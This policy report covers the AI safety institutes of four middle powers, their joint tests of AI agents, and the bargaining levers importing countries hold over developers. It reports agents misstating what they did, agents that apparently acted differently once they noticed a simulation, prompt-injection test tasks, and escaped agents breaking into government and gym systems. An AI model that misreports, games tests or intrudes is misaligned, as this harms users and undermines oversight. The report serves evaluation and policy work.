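In November 2026, OpenAI began letting outsiders work on its premises to assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the arrangements, which include a secure workspace and discussions with employees. The first four assessors are Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, none of which is a government body.

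### The four institutes

| Institute | Start | Published resources | Legal position | Work on agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Announced November 2025 | A$29.8 million over four years, then A$7.9 million a year | Not a regulator | Report on agents from different organisations; research on human oversight |
| Canada | November 2024 | C$50 million over five years | Not a regulator | Analysis for the 2025 joint test |
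| Singapore | May 2024 | Grew out of a university centre founded with S$50 million in 2022 | Not a regulator | Led half of the joint test; further tests with South Korea |
| South Korea | November 2024 | About 30 planned staff | Legal basis in the AI Basic Act; the ministry enforces the Act | Variations on the joint test; further tests with Singapore |

The British institute, by comparison, has had about £66 million a year, several times as much as Australia's or Canada's.

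Shepparton News reported that the Australian institute had begun testing models by mid-2026 under its general manager, Kate Conroy. Andrew Charlton, the assistant technology minister, said the time to deal with models that cheat or deceive was while the behaviour was "still confined to the testing lab". Ed Husic, who had championed the mandatory guardrails, welcomed the work but complained that the government had let 12 months go by.

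South Korea's institute has the firmest legal basis but does not yet get much information from it. Jie (2026) reports in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that officials said in January 2026 they believed no model, domestic or foreign, met the criteria for the Act's strictest safety duties. Outside estimates had put a few American models above the computing threshold, but the criteria also include a model's risks. No developer has to submit safety results under those duties unless the ministry decides that a model qualifies.

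### The 2025 joint test of agents

The institutes' most detailed public work on agents is a joint test whose results came out in July 2025. Nine members of an international network took part: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The United States did not take part, although it had joined the network's two earlier exercises. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led those on hacking.

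For the fraud and leakage tests, the institutes wrote or adapted 156 tasks in English and translated them into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. The full report, *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), describes three kinds of task. In the first, the user requested something harmful, such as a fake passport, and the agent should have refused. In the second, the request was harmless, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction, such as one to send the user's money to a stranger. In the third, an ordinary request carried a risk that the user had not noticed. For example, an agent told to post tweets from a file had to notice that one contained a password. All the tools were simulated, so mistakes could not hurt anyone.

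Singapore ran the tests on two unnamed models, a large closed one and a smaller one with open weights. People from the participating institutes read the record of each attempt and marked it as a pass or fail. Two other AI models marked the same records so that the institutes could compare their marks with the human ones.

The larger model passed an average of about 46% of tasks across languages (from 33% to 57%), and the smaller one passed about 23% (from 14% to 35%). An agent could fail a task by doing something harmful, by refusing a harmless request, or by being unable to use its tools, so the pass rate reflects both safety and competence. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks failed in execution. The tests used models from 2025, so the results are a poor guide to how agents behave now.

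Pass rates differed less between languages than one might expect. The rate was about 40% in English and about 35% overall, but English had a higher rate only with the larger model. With 156 tasks, each run once, the margin of error for one model in one language is about eight percentage points either way. Seah and colleagues found no consistent pattern across languages and types of risk, and in a few cases the results were worse in English.

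Language mattered more for the markers. One AI marker disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The AI markers were usually too lenient. In one task, an agent had to move money out of stolen accounts, and both markers treated the request as harmless. This is a serious problem for cheap testing, because people cannot read thousands of long records in every language.

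Agents sometimes noticed that they were in a simulation. One created a false identity for a social security application while warning the user to use such simulations responsibly. It might have refused in a real setting, or it might have been looking for an excuse to comply. Testers cannot easily tell which is true unless the test's tools look real.

Korea's institute varied the test and found that larger models usually passed more often than smaller ones from the same family, with one exception in the fraud tasks. Changing the randomness of a model's output made no significant difference in those tasks.

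In the hacking tests, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office gave two open models 119 puzzles in which an agent must find hidden text by exploiting a weakness in a computer system. The choice of puzzles affected the success rate far more than any setting the testers changed. On the harder set, one model used up its text allowance in about 81% of its failed attempts, yet doubling the allowance barely helped. A government given a single score for a model's hacking ability should therefore find out which puzzles the model attempted.

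### A test of ordinary office work

Adan and colleagues found no later published exercise by the whole network, which took a new name in late 2025. Singapore and South Korea continued to work together and published a first account in January 2026. Their full report, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), followed in June.

This time the institutes gave three agents 12 routine tasks, including refunds, flight bookings and preparing for new employees, and checked whether they handled sensitive data properly when nobody was attacking them. In one task, an agent had to pass on an outgoing employee's work files without including private material. The agents had access to more information than they needed, as they often would in an office, and had to ask another AI model, which played the user, for any missing details.

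Each institute built its own test environment to see whether the results depended on the setup. The institutes replaced broad questions, such as whether any sensitive information had leaked, with 5 to 15 specific checks per task, such as whether an email contained a password. They also recorded when a check did not apply. Otherwise, an agent that failed to send an email, and so could not leak anything in it, would look safer than one that completed the task.

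None of the agents was fully correct and fully safe across all the tasks. Agents often completed a task but read records they did not need or gave information to the wrong person. For example, a refund agent could pay the right amount but include another customer's details in its reply. The shop would see a satisfied customer and might never learn about the leak. Baek and colleagues also found agents whose accounts of what they had done did not match their actions, so deployers have good reason to check logs instead of relying on an agent's own report.

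### What developers have promised governments

An institute can do all these tests with public access or open models, but deeper testing requires the developer's agreement. Australia's agreement with Anthropic is the easiest to judge because the Australian Government (2026) published the full text, which both sides signed on 1 April 2026. On safety, the two sides intend to hold "technical exchanges and collaborations" with bodies including the Australian institute, to improve their shared understanding of AI's capabilities and risks. The agreement does not promise access to models before release or require incident reporting, and it has no legal effect. Most of the remaining text concerns research, energy, skills and business.

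Anthropic described the agreement more generously in its announcement, promising to share findings on emerging capabilities and risks and to take part in joint safety evaluations. The company may well do both, but Australia could not enforce either promise.

Microsoft has also signed a memorandum with the Australian government. Australian Manufacturing's *Australian gov’t signs AI agreement with Microsoft under national plan* mentions a contribution to Australia's AI safety and security alongside investment in data centres. OpenAI's October 2025 memorandum with South Korea's science ministry was mainly about data centres.

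No agreement with Australia appears to have covered the June 2026 breach. Anthropic's memorandum could not bind OpenAI, and even if OpenAI had signed the same text, it would not have had to give a warning. The state of South Australia signed a memorandum with OpenAI in August, after the breach (Godde, *South Australian Premier Peter Malinauskas pens deal with ChatGPT developer*).

Larger countries have obtained more access, though their agreements are not binding either. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to major models before and after release (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). The UK government's *Memorandum of understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* is also voluntary, and mentions a possible new programme for sharing technical information.

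Voluntary access can work for years if both sides benefit. But an evaluator who depends on a company's goodwill has a reason to avoid findings that would annoy the company. Adan and colleagues consider this pressure a threat to independence even without censorship. A legal right to test, or a clause requiring the developer to report incidents within a fixed time, would remove some of that pressure. Any government could request such a clause in its next memorandum.

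### Findings that changed a product

The clearest case of a public institute improving an agent comes from the United States. In September 2025, OpenAI said that the American institute had found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent. An attacker could have combined them to take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they were logged in. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses within one business day. In October 2026, when it announced an agreement to explore joint work with the Polish research institute NASK, OpenAI again credited American, British and other public institutes with helping it find and fix weaknesses in agents. These accounts come from the company, but the quick fix suggests that the finding was specific and useful.

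There seems to be no comparable public case from the Australian, Canadian, Singaporean or South Korean institutes, and no public case of any of them delaying a model's release. The joint test was unlikely to produce such a case, because it was meant to improve testing methods and did not name the models. A developer may have fixed something after reading the results, but outsiders could not tell.

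### Whether small institutes duplicate British and American work

A frontier model is mostly the same in Australia as in Britain, so if the British institute has established that a model can help a novice write malicious software, an Australian test of the same skill adds little. Australia and Britain signed a memorandum in May 2026 to share information on risks and good testing practice, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). For the most dangerous skills, A$7.9 million a year is probably better spent using Britain's results than repeating its tests.

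The Strategist makes the opposing case that Australia needs "sovereign" evaluations, partly to have a say in international discussions. The roles in the joint tests give this some support. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysis. There is no record of Canada running models in any of the three exercises, though it wrote the analyses for Cantonese and Farsi in one of them. It is unclear whether Canada chose this role, but an institute that never runs a model will have trouble checking a result it doubts or testing a risk that its partners consider unimportant.

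Local languages give Singapore and South Korea a strong reason to test models themselves, though this reason is much weaker for Australia. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) reports that Singapore's earlier red-teaming challenge, in which people deliberately tried to make models misbehave, found weaker safeguards in regional languages than in English. The joint test of agents found no such consistent gap, perhaps because so many of the agents' failures came from using tools badly. But the AI markers' errors in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili would have gone unnoticed without people who could read those languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) records that the network's previous test, of chatbots, also covered Malay and Cantonese.

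Markers in the joint test had trouble agreeing on whether an agent could send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. The answer depends partly on local privacy law and on what patients expect, so it may differ between Britain and South Korea.

Australia's best reason to run its own tests is to see how agents behave on local computer systems. The Medicare agent got in through an old government website, and the gym agent exploited a badly built booking system. The British institute is unlikely to build copies of Services Australia's websites to test what agents do when they are blocked. The Australian institute could, starting with models that anyone can buy or download. The tests would show which agents try to break in and which sites Services Australia should repair first.

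## What importing countries can demand or withhold

If Australia's institute finds that an agent tries to break into government websites, only the developer can retrain the model. To get the developer to do so, the government must be able to offer or withhold something the developer wants. A single country has at least seven ways to do this.

| Lever | What the developer wants | Who can use it | Use so far |
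|---|---|---|---|
| Entry to the market | Customers and revenue | Parliament | South Korea attaches duties; Australia plans to |
| Suspension of a service | New users and steady sales | A regulator | South Korea, with DeepSeek in 2025 |
| Public procurement | Contracts, and the reassurance they give other buyers | Government agencies | Mainly to protect data and security |
| Data-centre land and power | Sites, electricity and quick approval | National, state and local governments | Australia, for energy and water; safety conditions under discussion |
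| A needed input | Memory chips, for example | Governments that license exports | No known use over AI safety |
| Liability in local courts | To avoid damages and disclosure of records | Victims and regulators | No known judgment against a frontier developer over an agent |
| Publicity | Public trust | Anyone with evidence | Australia, after the Medicare breach |

### Entry to the market

A government that sets conditions of entry can act before a company does something wrong. South Korea already sets such conditions, and the International Trade Administration advises American firms to deal with AI governance "at market entry, not after launch". Australia's six planned duties would require more.

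Some evidence suggests that such conditions work for a large market. Brookings doubts that regulation can end Europe's dependence, but accepts that access to the European market has changed how large American technology companies behave. Australia has about 28 million people and the EU about 450 million, so companies may not comply with the same demand from Australia. A condition of entry also works only if the company believes the government would exclude it even though local shops and banks would lose the models they use.

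### How South Korea changed DeepSeek

The best evidence of a single country changing a foreign developer's product comes from South Korea. The Chinese company DeepSeek launched its chatbot there in January 2025. At the end of the month, the country's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, asked the company how it handled personal data and began examining the app. On 10 February DeepSeek appointed a Korean law firm as its domestic agent. It admitted that it had neglected local privacy laws in its global launch and promised to cooperate, according to Asia Business Daily's *Existing Users Advised Not to Enter Personal Information*.

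By then the commission had found that DeepSeek's app collected too much data, did not properly tell users who else received it, and sent some of it to ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. Correcting these problems would take time, so the commission recommended that DeepSeek suspend the app in the meantime. DeepSeek agreed, which made the suspension formally the company's own, and new downloads from Apple's and Google's Korean app stores stopped on the evening of 15 February.

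The suspension was also narrow. People who already had the app could keep using it, and anyone could still use DeepSeek through a web browser, according to PBS's *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns*. Nam Seok, who ran the investigation, said blocking these users would not be easy. The commission could only advise them not to enter personal information.

DeepSeek still had a reason to settle. In March the commission's chair, Ko Hak-su, said the company considered the Korean market important and had promised to try to comply with the law, Asia Business Daily reported.

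The commission announced on 24 April that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data to four companies in China and the United States. Nam said that ChatGPT also sends data abroad, but that DeepSeek had done so without informing users or getting their permission, according to Daum's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information*. The data included users' prompts, which went to Volcano, ByteDance's cloud service. DeepSeek said it used Volcano to improve security and the user experience. It also claimed not to collect data from children under 14, but did not check users' ages at registration, according to Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025).

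The commission issued recommendations that would count as a formal correction order if DeepSeek accepted them within ten days. DeepSeek would then have to report what it had done, but Asia Business Daily reported that it could decide when to resume downloads. It resumed them on 28 April, 72 days after the suspension began.

| Problem | Position when downloads resumed |
|---|---|
| Prompts sent to Volcano | DeepSeek had blocked new transfers from 10 April; the commission had not verified deletion of the old ones |
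| No notice of transfers abroad | The privacy policy disclosed four foreign recipients and let users refuse |
| Privacy policy only in Chinese and English | A Korean version, with extra terms for South Korea |
| No age check | An age check, added during the inspection |
| No way to keep prompts out of training | An opt-out, which also let users have their prompts deleted |

Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* called this partial acceptance. The lack of proof that those prompts were deleted is a serious gap, because they were the most sensitive data involved. The commission addressed the suspension and the corrections again in a November 2025 finding, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek*.

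The commission very probably caused most of the changes. They closely matched its complaints, and DeepSeek would have had little reason to write special terms for South Korea if it had been responding only to pressure from elsewhere. The effect of the suspension is harder to isolate, because DeepSeek had appointed an agent and promised to cooperate five days before the suspension began. The inquiry alone might have achieved some of the changes, though perhaps more slowly. The commission's inspection of six other language model providers the year before took about five months.

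### What a suspension could cost a developer

DeepSeek's case involved privacy law, but South Korea's AI Basic Act also allows fines and suspensions. A calculation with invented numbers shows why the second would worry a large developer far more. Suppose a company earns $500 million a year in a country and is considering whether to ignore a safety rule. It expects a 50% chance of a penalty. The expected cost is the chance of the penalty multiplied by the loss:

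- A $21,000 fine, close to the Korean maximum, costs 0.5 × $21,000 = $10,500.
- A 30-day suspension loses 30/365 of a year's revenue, or about $41 million, so its expected cost is about $20.5 million.

Suppose obeying the rule would cost $2 million. The fine would not deter the company even if it were certain to be imposed. The suspension would deter it at any probability above about 5%, because 5% of $41 million is roughly $2 million.

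This simple model counts lost revenue but not the computing costs a company saves while its service is suspended. If running the service costs 60 cents for every dollar earned, the expected loss of profit falls to about $8.2 million. But the loss could grow if customers who switch to a competitor during the month never return, or if regulators in other countries start their own investigations. DeepSeek's app was free, so the company probably cared more about losing new users than about a month's revenue.

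The most important omission is that the chance of a penalty depends on how much it would hurt the country imposing it. If a full suspension stopped the hardware shop's refund agent and its bank's payment agent on the same morning, ministers would hear complaints within hours. A developer that expects them to back down might put the chance of a penalty at 2%, which cuts the expected cost to about $0.8 million, less than the cost of obeying. The Korean commission avoided this problem by stopping only new downloads. A narrow suspension costs the developer less, but a regulator can more easily go through with it.

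The calculation also assumes that the company can comply cheaply in one country. If the rule required it to spend $600 million retraining a model it sells worldwide, even losing a full year of local revenue would cost less.

### Land and power for data centres

Developers need sites with plenty of electricity, which are scarce. Chatham House thinks energy could plausibly be the main constraint on AI by 2030, and that it may offer middle powers more potential leverage than any other ingredient of a national AI industry. Canada, for instance, has clean, fairly cheap electricity and a climate that makes data centres easier to cool.

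Australia has started attaching conditions to data centres. The Australian Government's *Expectations of data centres and AI infrastructure developers* (2026) covers the national interest, energy, water, jobs and local research. Federal regulators prioritise the projects that best meet these expectations. Clayton Utz's *Great expectations* notes that the document appears to cover the infrastructure and not the models running on it. A developer could therefore meet all five expectations and still train an unsafe model at its data centre.

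The mandatory standards that Albanese announced in July 2026 might close this gap. In his release, he promised a simpler way to verify compliance with "energy, water, safety and other requirements", but did not explain what safety meant. State and territory leaders backed the plan on 26 August. Mansour, Webb and colleagues (2026), in *Nine governments, one rulebook*, expect governments to enforce the energy rules by refusing to connect a data centre to the grid until it complies, which would be a powerful sanction. But they could not tell what the plan's conditions "associated with delivering AI training" would involve.

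In September the Prime Minister's department began consulting on these conditions. Its paper, *Getting it right* (PM&C, 2026), treats them separately from the rules for buildings and includes security and safety along with local skills and protection for artists. International Business Times' *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026) also lists the safety of frontier models as a subject of the consultation.

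At a parliamentary hearing on 18 September, Australian officials described what they hoped to gain from companies that train models in the country, according to Information Age's *'Matter of urgency'* (2026). Abigail Bradshaw, head of the Australian Signals Directorate, suggested that these companies could be required to let the government test their newest models early and propose safety improvements. She said her agency was learning about escaped agents "largely through media reporting and voluntary conversations". Cameron Gifford, from the Prime Minister's department, wanted "access and influence" with the companies.

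These companies also want permission to train on Australian books, music and journalism, which the government controls. An official told the same hearing that copyright was frontier developers' "key concern". Documents tabled that month showed the government was considering whether to allow such training if developers signed deals with a substantial number of rights holders. It could ask for safety commitments in return, but writers and musicians might reasonably object to giving up some copyright protection to secure them.

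No single government controls data-centre approvals in Australia. Queensland and the Northern Territory opposed most of the planned data-centre rules (Stan, 2026, *Queensland and NT reject Australia's data centre energy rules*). The federal government then stopped insisting that data centres run only on renewable energy, Mansour and colleagues report. OpenAI's planned 612-megawatt site in Sydney needs approval from New South Wales. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic's Queensland project needed approval from the state and from the federal board that reviews foreign investment.

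So far, the approvals have had little to do with AI safety. Anthropic has signed up for the first stage of Western Downs Digital Park, a huge planned data centre in Queensland. *Western Downs Data Centre Clears Federal Check, Council Next* (Sean, 2026) reports that the national environment regulator decided on 25 November that the project needed no further federal assessment. The regulator considered matters such as threatened species and wetlands. The local council still has to decide, with 598 public submissions to read and no deadline, but a rural council is poorly equipped to judge whether a model might escape its test environment.

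The government's leverage also depends on timing. Before approval, the developer needs permission but can still look for a site in another country. After construction, moving is harder, but the threat to cut off the site is less convincing because locals would lose money. Anthropic would be a tenant at Western Downs, and the project's backers include the Australian investment firms Dexus and Macquarie Capital. The consultation paper also weakens the government's position by stating publicly that Australia "cannot afford to forgo data centre investment".

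### Government contracts

An agency can refuse to buy a product without waiting for a new law. Australia ordered DeepSeek off federal government devices in February 2025 on security grounds. Chris Crozier, the Department of Defence's chief AI officer, told the September hearing that the military could not depend on technology abroad "where someone can have a bad day and turn it off". Defence wants the computing, software, data and decision-making all in Australia. That would protect the supply of AI, but running a model in Australia would probably not stop it from misbehaving.

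Australia's Digital Transformation Agency publishes model clauses for contracts to buy AI, but they cover only the system an agency is buying, not the developer's other research. South Korea gives purchasing preference to products assessed for their effects on basic rights, which rewards suppliers for checking their products but doesn't require them to train their models differently. No importing country seems to have published a contract that requires a frontier developer to change its training or report incidents involving agents it has not released.

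Australia could fairly easily add a reporting clause to its government contracts. A supplier would have to notify the government within 72 hours of learning that any of its agents, including unreleased ones, had entered a government system without permission. The clause would bind only companies with government contracts, but several of the largest companies are likely to have them.

Agencies already depend on the companies they would be threatening to drop. GovAI, the federal government's AI platform, runs on Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, and Amazon will operate a A$2 billion cloud for top-secret data from 2027, according to *Sovereignty through managed dependence* (Merchant, 2026). The government has no alternative ready for its top-secret work. It has the most bargaining power when it first signs a contract or has a second supplier waiting.

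### Korean memory chips

An AI processor sits idle if data reaches it too slowly. High-bandwidth memory reduces the delay by stacking memory chips close to the processor, and South Korean companies such as Samsung and SK Hynix are among the leading makers. These companies are private, but the South Korean government can control what they export. If it restricted exports of this memory, American developers would struggle to get enough new hardware to train their models.

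*How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if the United States denied middle powers its best AI and China offered them access, they should stop sending AI chips to the United States and reconsider their diplomatic and military support. No country has publicly tried this to win access or to make AI safer.

The Netherlands offers the closest test of whether controlling a needed input gives a small country leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. From 2022 to 2024, the United States pressed the Dutch government to restrict sales of ASML's slightly older machines to China. Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints*, which draws on interviews with former senior officials from both countries, concludes that ASML alone gave the Dutch little leverage.

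The Dutch restricted the sales in June 2023. In October the United States claimed authority over more of ASML's machines under its own export rules. None of the former American officials cited fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason for not moving faster. They had held back mainly to protect the alliance, and several regretted doing so. But the Dutch do not seem to have threatened to withhold machines from American customers, so the case shows only that Dutch control of a needed input did not by itself worry these officials. An explicit threat might have worked better or led to a much worse outcome.

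Dylan sets three conditions for leverage, and South Korea meets them only partly. The input must be hard to replace, which is true of Korean memory in the short run, although the American company Micron also makes it. The United States must lose more than South Korea if supply stops, which is doubtful because semiconductors are South Korea's largest export. South Korea must also be able to withstand retaliation, but it relies on the United States for military protection. Brookings advises against using such positions to apply pressure, preferring to treat mutual dependence as a reason for all sides to show restraint. Seoul would have little reason to risk its main export over a safety test when it could fine or suspend the service instead.

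### Courts and publicity

A victim can sue without a minister's approval, and a developer may fear having to hand over its internal records as much as paying damages. The Trivago case showed that an Australian court can penalise a foreign company over an algorithm. Courts' authority may even extend to how models are trained. Canadian news publishers sued OpenAI for using their articles to train its models, and in November 2025 an Ontario court ruled that it could hear the case. But a copyright judgment might only change what OpenAI pays for data. The Medicare breach involved safety much more directly, but it led to no charges and there was no obvious plaintiff.

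Publicity is quicker. After the breach, Albanese expressed "extreme concern" directly to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI then apologised publicly and supported mandatory reporting. The government got these modest results without any new law, though OpenAI was also under pressure over other incidents at the time.

Bad publicity can also affect planning decisions. Rob Nicholls, a researcher at the University of Sydney, told The Straits Times that the demand for public support has to go "up the stack", from the building to the AI inside it. Abigail Boyd, who chairs a New South Wales inquiry into data centres, wants the state to consider the social harms of the technology before it approves large sites.

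Publicity works only if someone finds out about a problem. A company that expects a scandal whenever it honestly reports one has a reason to keep quiet unless the law requires it to report.

### The case that middle powers have bargaining power

Several policy writers think middle powers have more bargaining power than their size suggests. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) at Cambridge argues that because AI depends on minerals, energy, chips, data and talent from many places, supply chains can give countries leverage far beyond their diplomatic weight. Chatham House recommends using location, market access and energy to secure investment in infrastructure, and putting the terms in formal agreements.

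Merchant makes the most specific proposal for Australia. She wants the country to use three assets, first to get into negotiations and then to improve the terms: its gallium (a metal used in some semiconductors), its land and energy for data centres, and its ability to test models for national security risks. As evidence, she cites the October 2025 meeting between Prime Minister Albanese and President Trump, where a promised technology deal accompanied agreements on minerals and defence. She admits that none of these assets yet gives Australia the leverage it needs.

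Anton Leicht is more doubtful. He tells middle powers that they "Don't Have The Cards" to build frontier models themselves, but he thinks they can still bargain. In *A Roadmap for AI Middle Powers*, he argues that they may need to contribute something valuable enough to give an allied great power a reason to share its best models. In *The Awareness Gap*, he adds that if much of the world regulated in ways that slowed AI sales, developers might attract less investment even with the American market intact. Losing that investment would hurt developers, but no single importing country could reduce it by much.

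Most of these arguments concern access to AI, and access can compete with safety. Merchant would let American companies build data centres in Australia if they guarantee computing capacity for running models there. A government that uses its bargaining power to secure supply has less left to demand outside tests. It would also look inconsistent if it insisted on getting every new model as soon as Americans do and then demanded that the developer delay one.

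### Local products and the model behind them

DeepSeek changed its app and how it handles data, but the commission's published demands did not include retraining the model to refuse dangerous requests or resist manipulation. A country can demand product changes fairly easily because they cost little to make, apply only within its borders, and can be checked by an official who downloads the app. The Korean opt-out came closest to affecting training, since it let users keep their prompts out of the training data, but it probably had a negligible effect on the model.

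Developers usually train a model abroad, once for all markets. To show that an importing country had changed that training, an investigator would need to know what the developer planned before the country made its demand and what it did afterwards. The investigator would also have to rule out other influences, such as American regulators, large customers or the developer's own staff. No public case involving Australia, Canada, Singapore or South Korea seems to meet this standard.

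Internal use is even harder to influence. Suspending ChatGPT in Australia would have punished OpenAI without disconnecting the Medicare agent. The threat of suspension could deter companies if the law allowed the government to suspend a company's public products after a break-in by one of its unreleased agents. But the government would have to learn about the break-in and be willing to inconvenience everyone who uses ChatGPT.

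A country can also keep a new model off its own market, but the developer can release it elsewhere. If Australia blocked a model, for example, an agent running on that model in another country could still reach Australian websites, and Australians could download the weights if the developer had published them.

A government would have more influence over a developer that trains models locally because it could inspect the site and question the staff. However, the developer could train its next model elsewhere. Australia's planned security duties would avoid this problem if Parliament applies them to work done abroad. A good first test would then be whether OpenAI can show Australian officials how it now confines its research agents in the United States.

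## What limits that leverage, and whether acting together helps

A developer that dislikes a country's rules can withdraw its product or release it late, and the American government can retaliate through trade. Sceptics add that countries that import AI have more to lose than the developers, because OpenAI could manage without Australian customers for a year more easily than Australian firms could manage without OpenAI.

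Anton Leicht makes the broadest version of this case, summarised in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). He argues that the EU has repeatedly delayed its AI Act and would find it politically hard to enforce against American developers. The US government treats control over American AI as a strategic matter. Technology rules that reached beyond a country's borders used to work partly because few people paid attention to them, but many people now do. Leicht concludes that middle powers should govern how people use AI and stop trying to change how developers build it.

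Schwab and colleagues examined the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, counting the EU as one. By 30 July 2026, only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU had a binding duty on developers to have their models evaluated. This finding fits Leicht's view, but it cannot show that such duties fail, because almost no jurisdiction has tried them.

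### Meta's removal of news in Canada

The best evidence on withdrawal comes from the response to Canada's Online News Act. The Act, passed in June 2023, requires Google and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to compensate news publishers. Google obtained an exemption by agreeing to pay publishers C$100 million a year. Meta refused, and by 9 August 2023 it had blocked news on both platforms for users in Canada.

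The Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Old News, New Reality* (2024) compared 25 days in mid-2023 with the same days a year later. Canadian news outlets had lost 85% of their engagement (likes, comments and shares) on Facebook and Instagram. They gained little elsewhere, so their total engagement across the main platforms fell by 43%. About 30% of the local outlets that used to post on social media had stopped posting.

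Meta lost little by blocking news in Canada. Within weeks, Paul and Scherer (2023) reported in *Meta's Canada news ban fails to dent Facebook usage* that Canadians were spending about as much time on Facebook as before. A year later, 86% of Canadians still used Facebook or Instagram every month, and only 22% knew about the block. Some users posted screenshots of articles instead of links, so Meta still had some news on its platforms without paying for it.

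The block is still in place. In November 2026, Politico reported that the government had been close to a deal with Meta, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says discussions with Meta 'confidential' following reports of possible deal* (2026). In return for an exemption from the Act, Meta would have let news back, sought commercial deals with publishers, and funded two jobs at the body that distributes Google's money. The report relies on one unnamed official, and the culture minister, Marc Miller, refused to discuss it.

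The Canadian media-policy blogger howardalaw (2026) objects in *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act* that Meta would pay nothing for news links and would only license articles for its AI products from publishers it chooses, which it was probably going to do anyway. Unifor, a union that campaigns for local news, told Miller in *Standing up for the Online News Act and rejecting a break for Meta* (2026) that any deal worth less than Google's would be a step backwards.

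Google paid under this law, perhaps because a search engine that cannot find news is much worse, while Facebook kept its users without news. An AI developer is more like Google, because if OpenAI withdrew its models from Canada, it would have nothing left to sell there. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, University of Surrey researchers Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) similarly argue that cutting off foreign users is commercially unattractive for American developers because they earn a growing share of their revenue abroad.

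Delaying a release costs a developer much less than withdrawing from a market. When Google opened its chatbot Bard to more than 180 countries in May 2023, it left out Canada and the EU. The EU got Bard that July, but Canada, where Google was still fighting the Online News Act, waited until early 2024. Outsiders cannot tell how much the dispute contributed to the delay. If a developer delayed a new model in Australia over a safety rule, it would lose a few months of extra sales, while Australian firms would compete with foreign rivals that already had the better model.

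### Trade retaliation

Canada's digital services tax shows how quickly trade pressure can work. The tax would have taken 3% of large technology companies' revenue from Canadian users, and American firms would have paid much of it. President Trump broke off trade talks over the tax on 27 June 2025, three days before the first payments were due. Two days later, Canada said it would drop the tax, and the talks resumed.

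The Online News Act has lasted longer. In January 2026 the minister's office told The Logic (2026) that the government had "no intention" of changing the Act despite American pressure, although two sources said officials were already discussing changes with Meta. The reported deal was part of wider trade talks. Canada ended those talks in August, accusing the White House of last-minute demands that threatened its sovereignty, so there are limits to what Canada will give up. But Meta can wait. Its Canadian policy director said in November that trade talks would "very likely" settle the matter. *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act* (Heer, 2026) considers that remark a pressure tactic.

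Australia has also annoyed the American government with its social media ban for under-16s and its levies on platforms that carry news. The Straits Times reports that American officials called a plan to make companies responsible for users' safety "censorship". Henry Fraser, the technology-law researcher, thinks Australian ministers either do not expect retaliation over AI or have decided that voters' concerns matter more.

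No country seems to have faced a tariff over an AI safety law so far. Such a law should be easier to defend than a tax, because it takes no money from companies that comply. OpenAI and Anthropic also support mandatory reporting of break-ins. The United States has its own testing scheme, under an order Trump signed in June 2026 that asks developers to let American agencies test models for 30 days before release (Chatham House, *In the face of growing AI cyber threats*, 2026). Compliance is voluntary, though, and Washington may object more strongly if another country makes testing compulsory. A fine of 3% of an American company's worldwide revenue would probably cause the most trouble, because it would look much like the tax that Canada dropped.

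### Models reserved for chosen organisations

The American government can also cut off access to the models themselves. In 2026 Anthropic extended access to Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries, which *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) does not name. The paper reports that less than two weeks later, on 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to Mythos or its more limited public version, Fable. The order led Anthropic to suspend both models worldwide.

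Allies were not exempt at first, and the department published no criteria. On 26 June it let certain trusted partners use Mythos again, and foreign users regained access to Fable on 1 July, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. The administration also seems to have pressed OpenAI to limit access to a new model before it lifted the restrictions on both companies. Meanwhile, the G7 was discussing "trusted partner" access to American models, as Stan (2026) reported in *China pitches free AI for the developing world*.

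Woodward and Rogoyski warn that governments may have to accept conditions such as limits on technology cooperation with China to stay on such a list. The United Arab Emirates has already accepted such terms. A list of trusted partners could also weaken safety rules in importing countries, because a government that hopes to stay on it has a reason not to upset Washington by fining an American developer.

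Australia has less reason to worry if its agencies can manage without these models. In May 2026 the Department of Home Affairs told them that they "do not need access to the most advanced frontier AI models to stay protected", according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. Under this mandatory advice, agencies must start with basic measures such as installing security updates, and can then use AI for defence. The basics come first because frontier AI makes known weaknesses and old systems more dangerous, according to the Australian Government's *Cyber Security Readiness in the Frontier AI Era* (2026).

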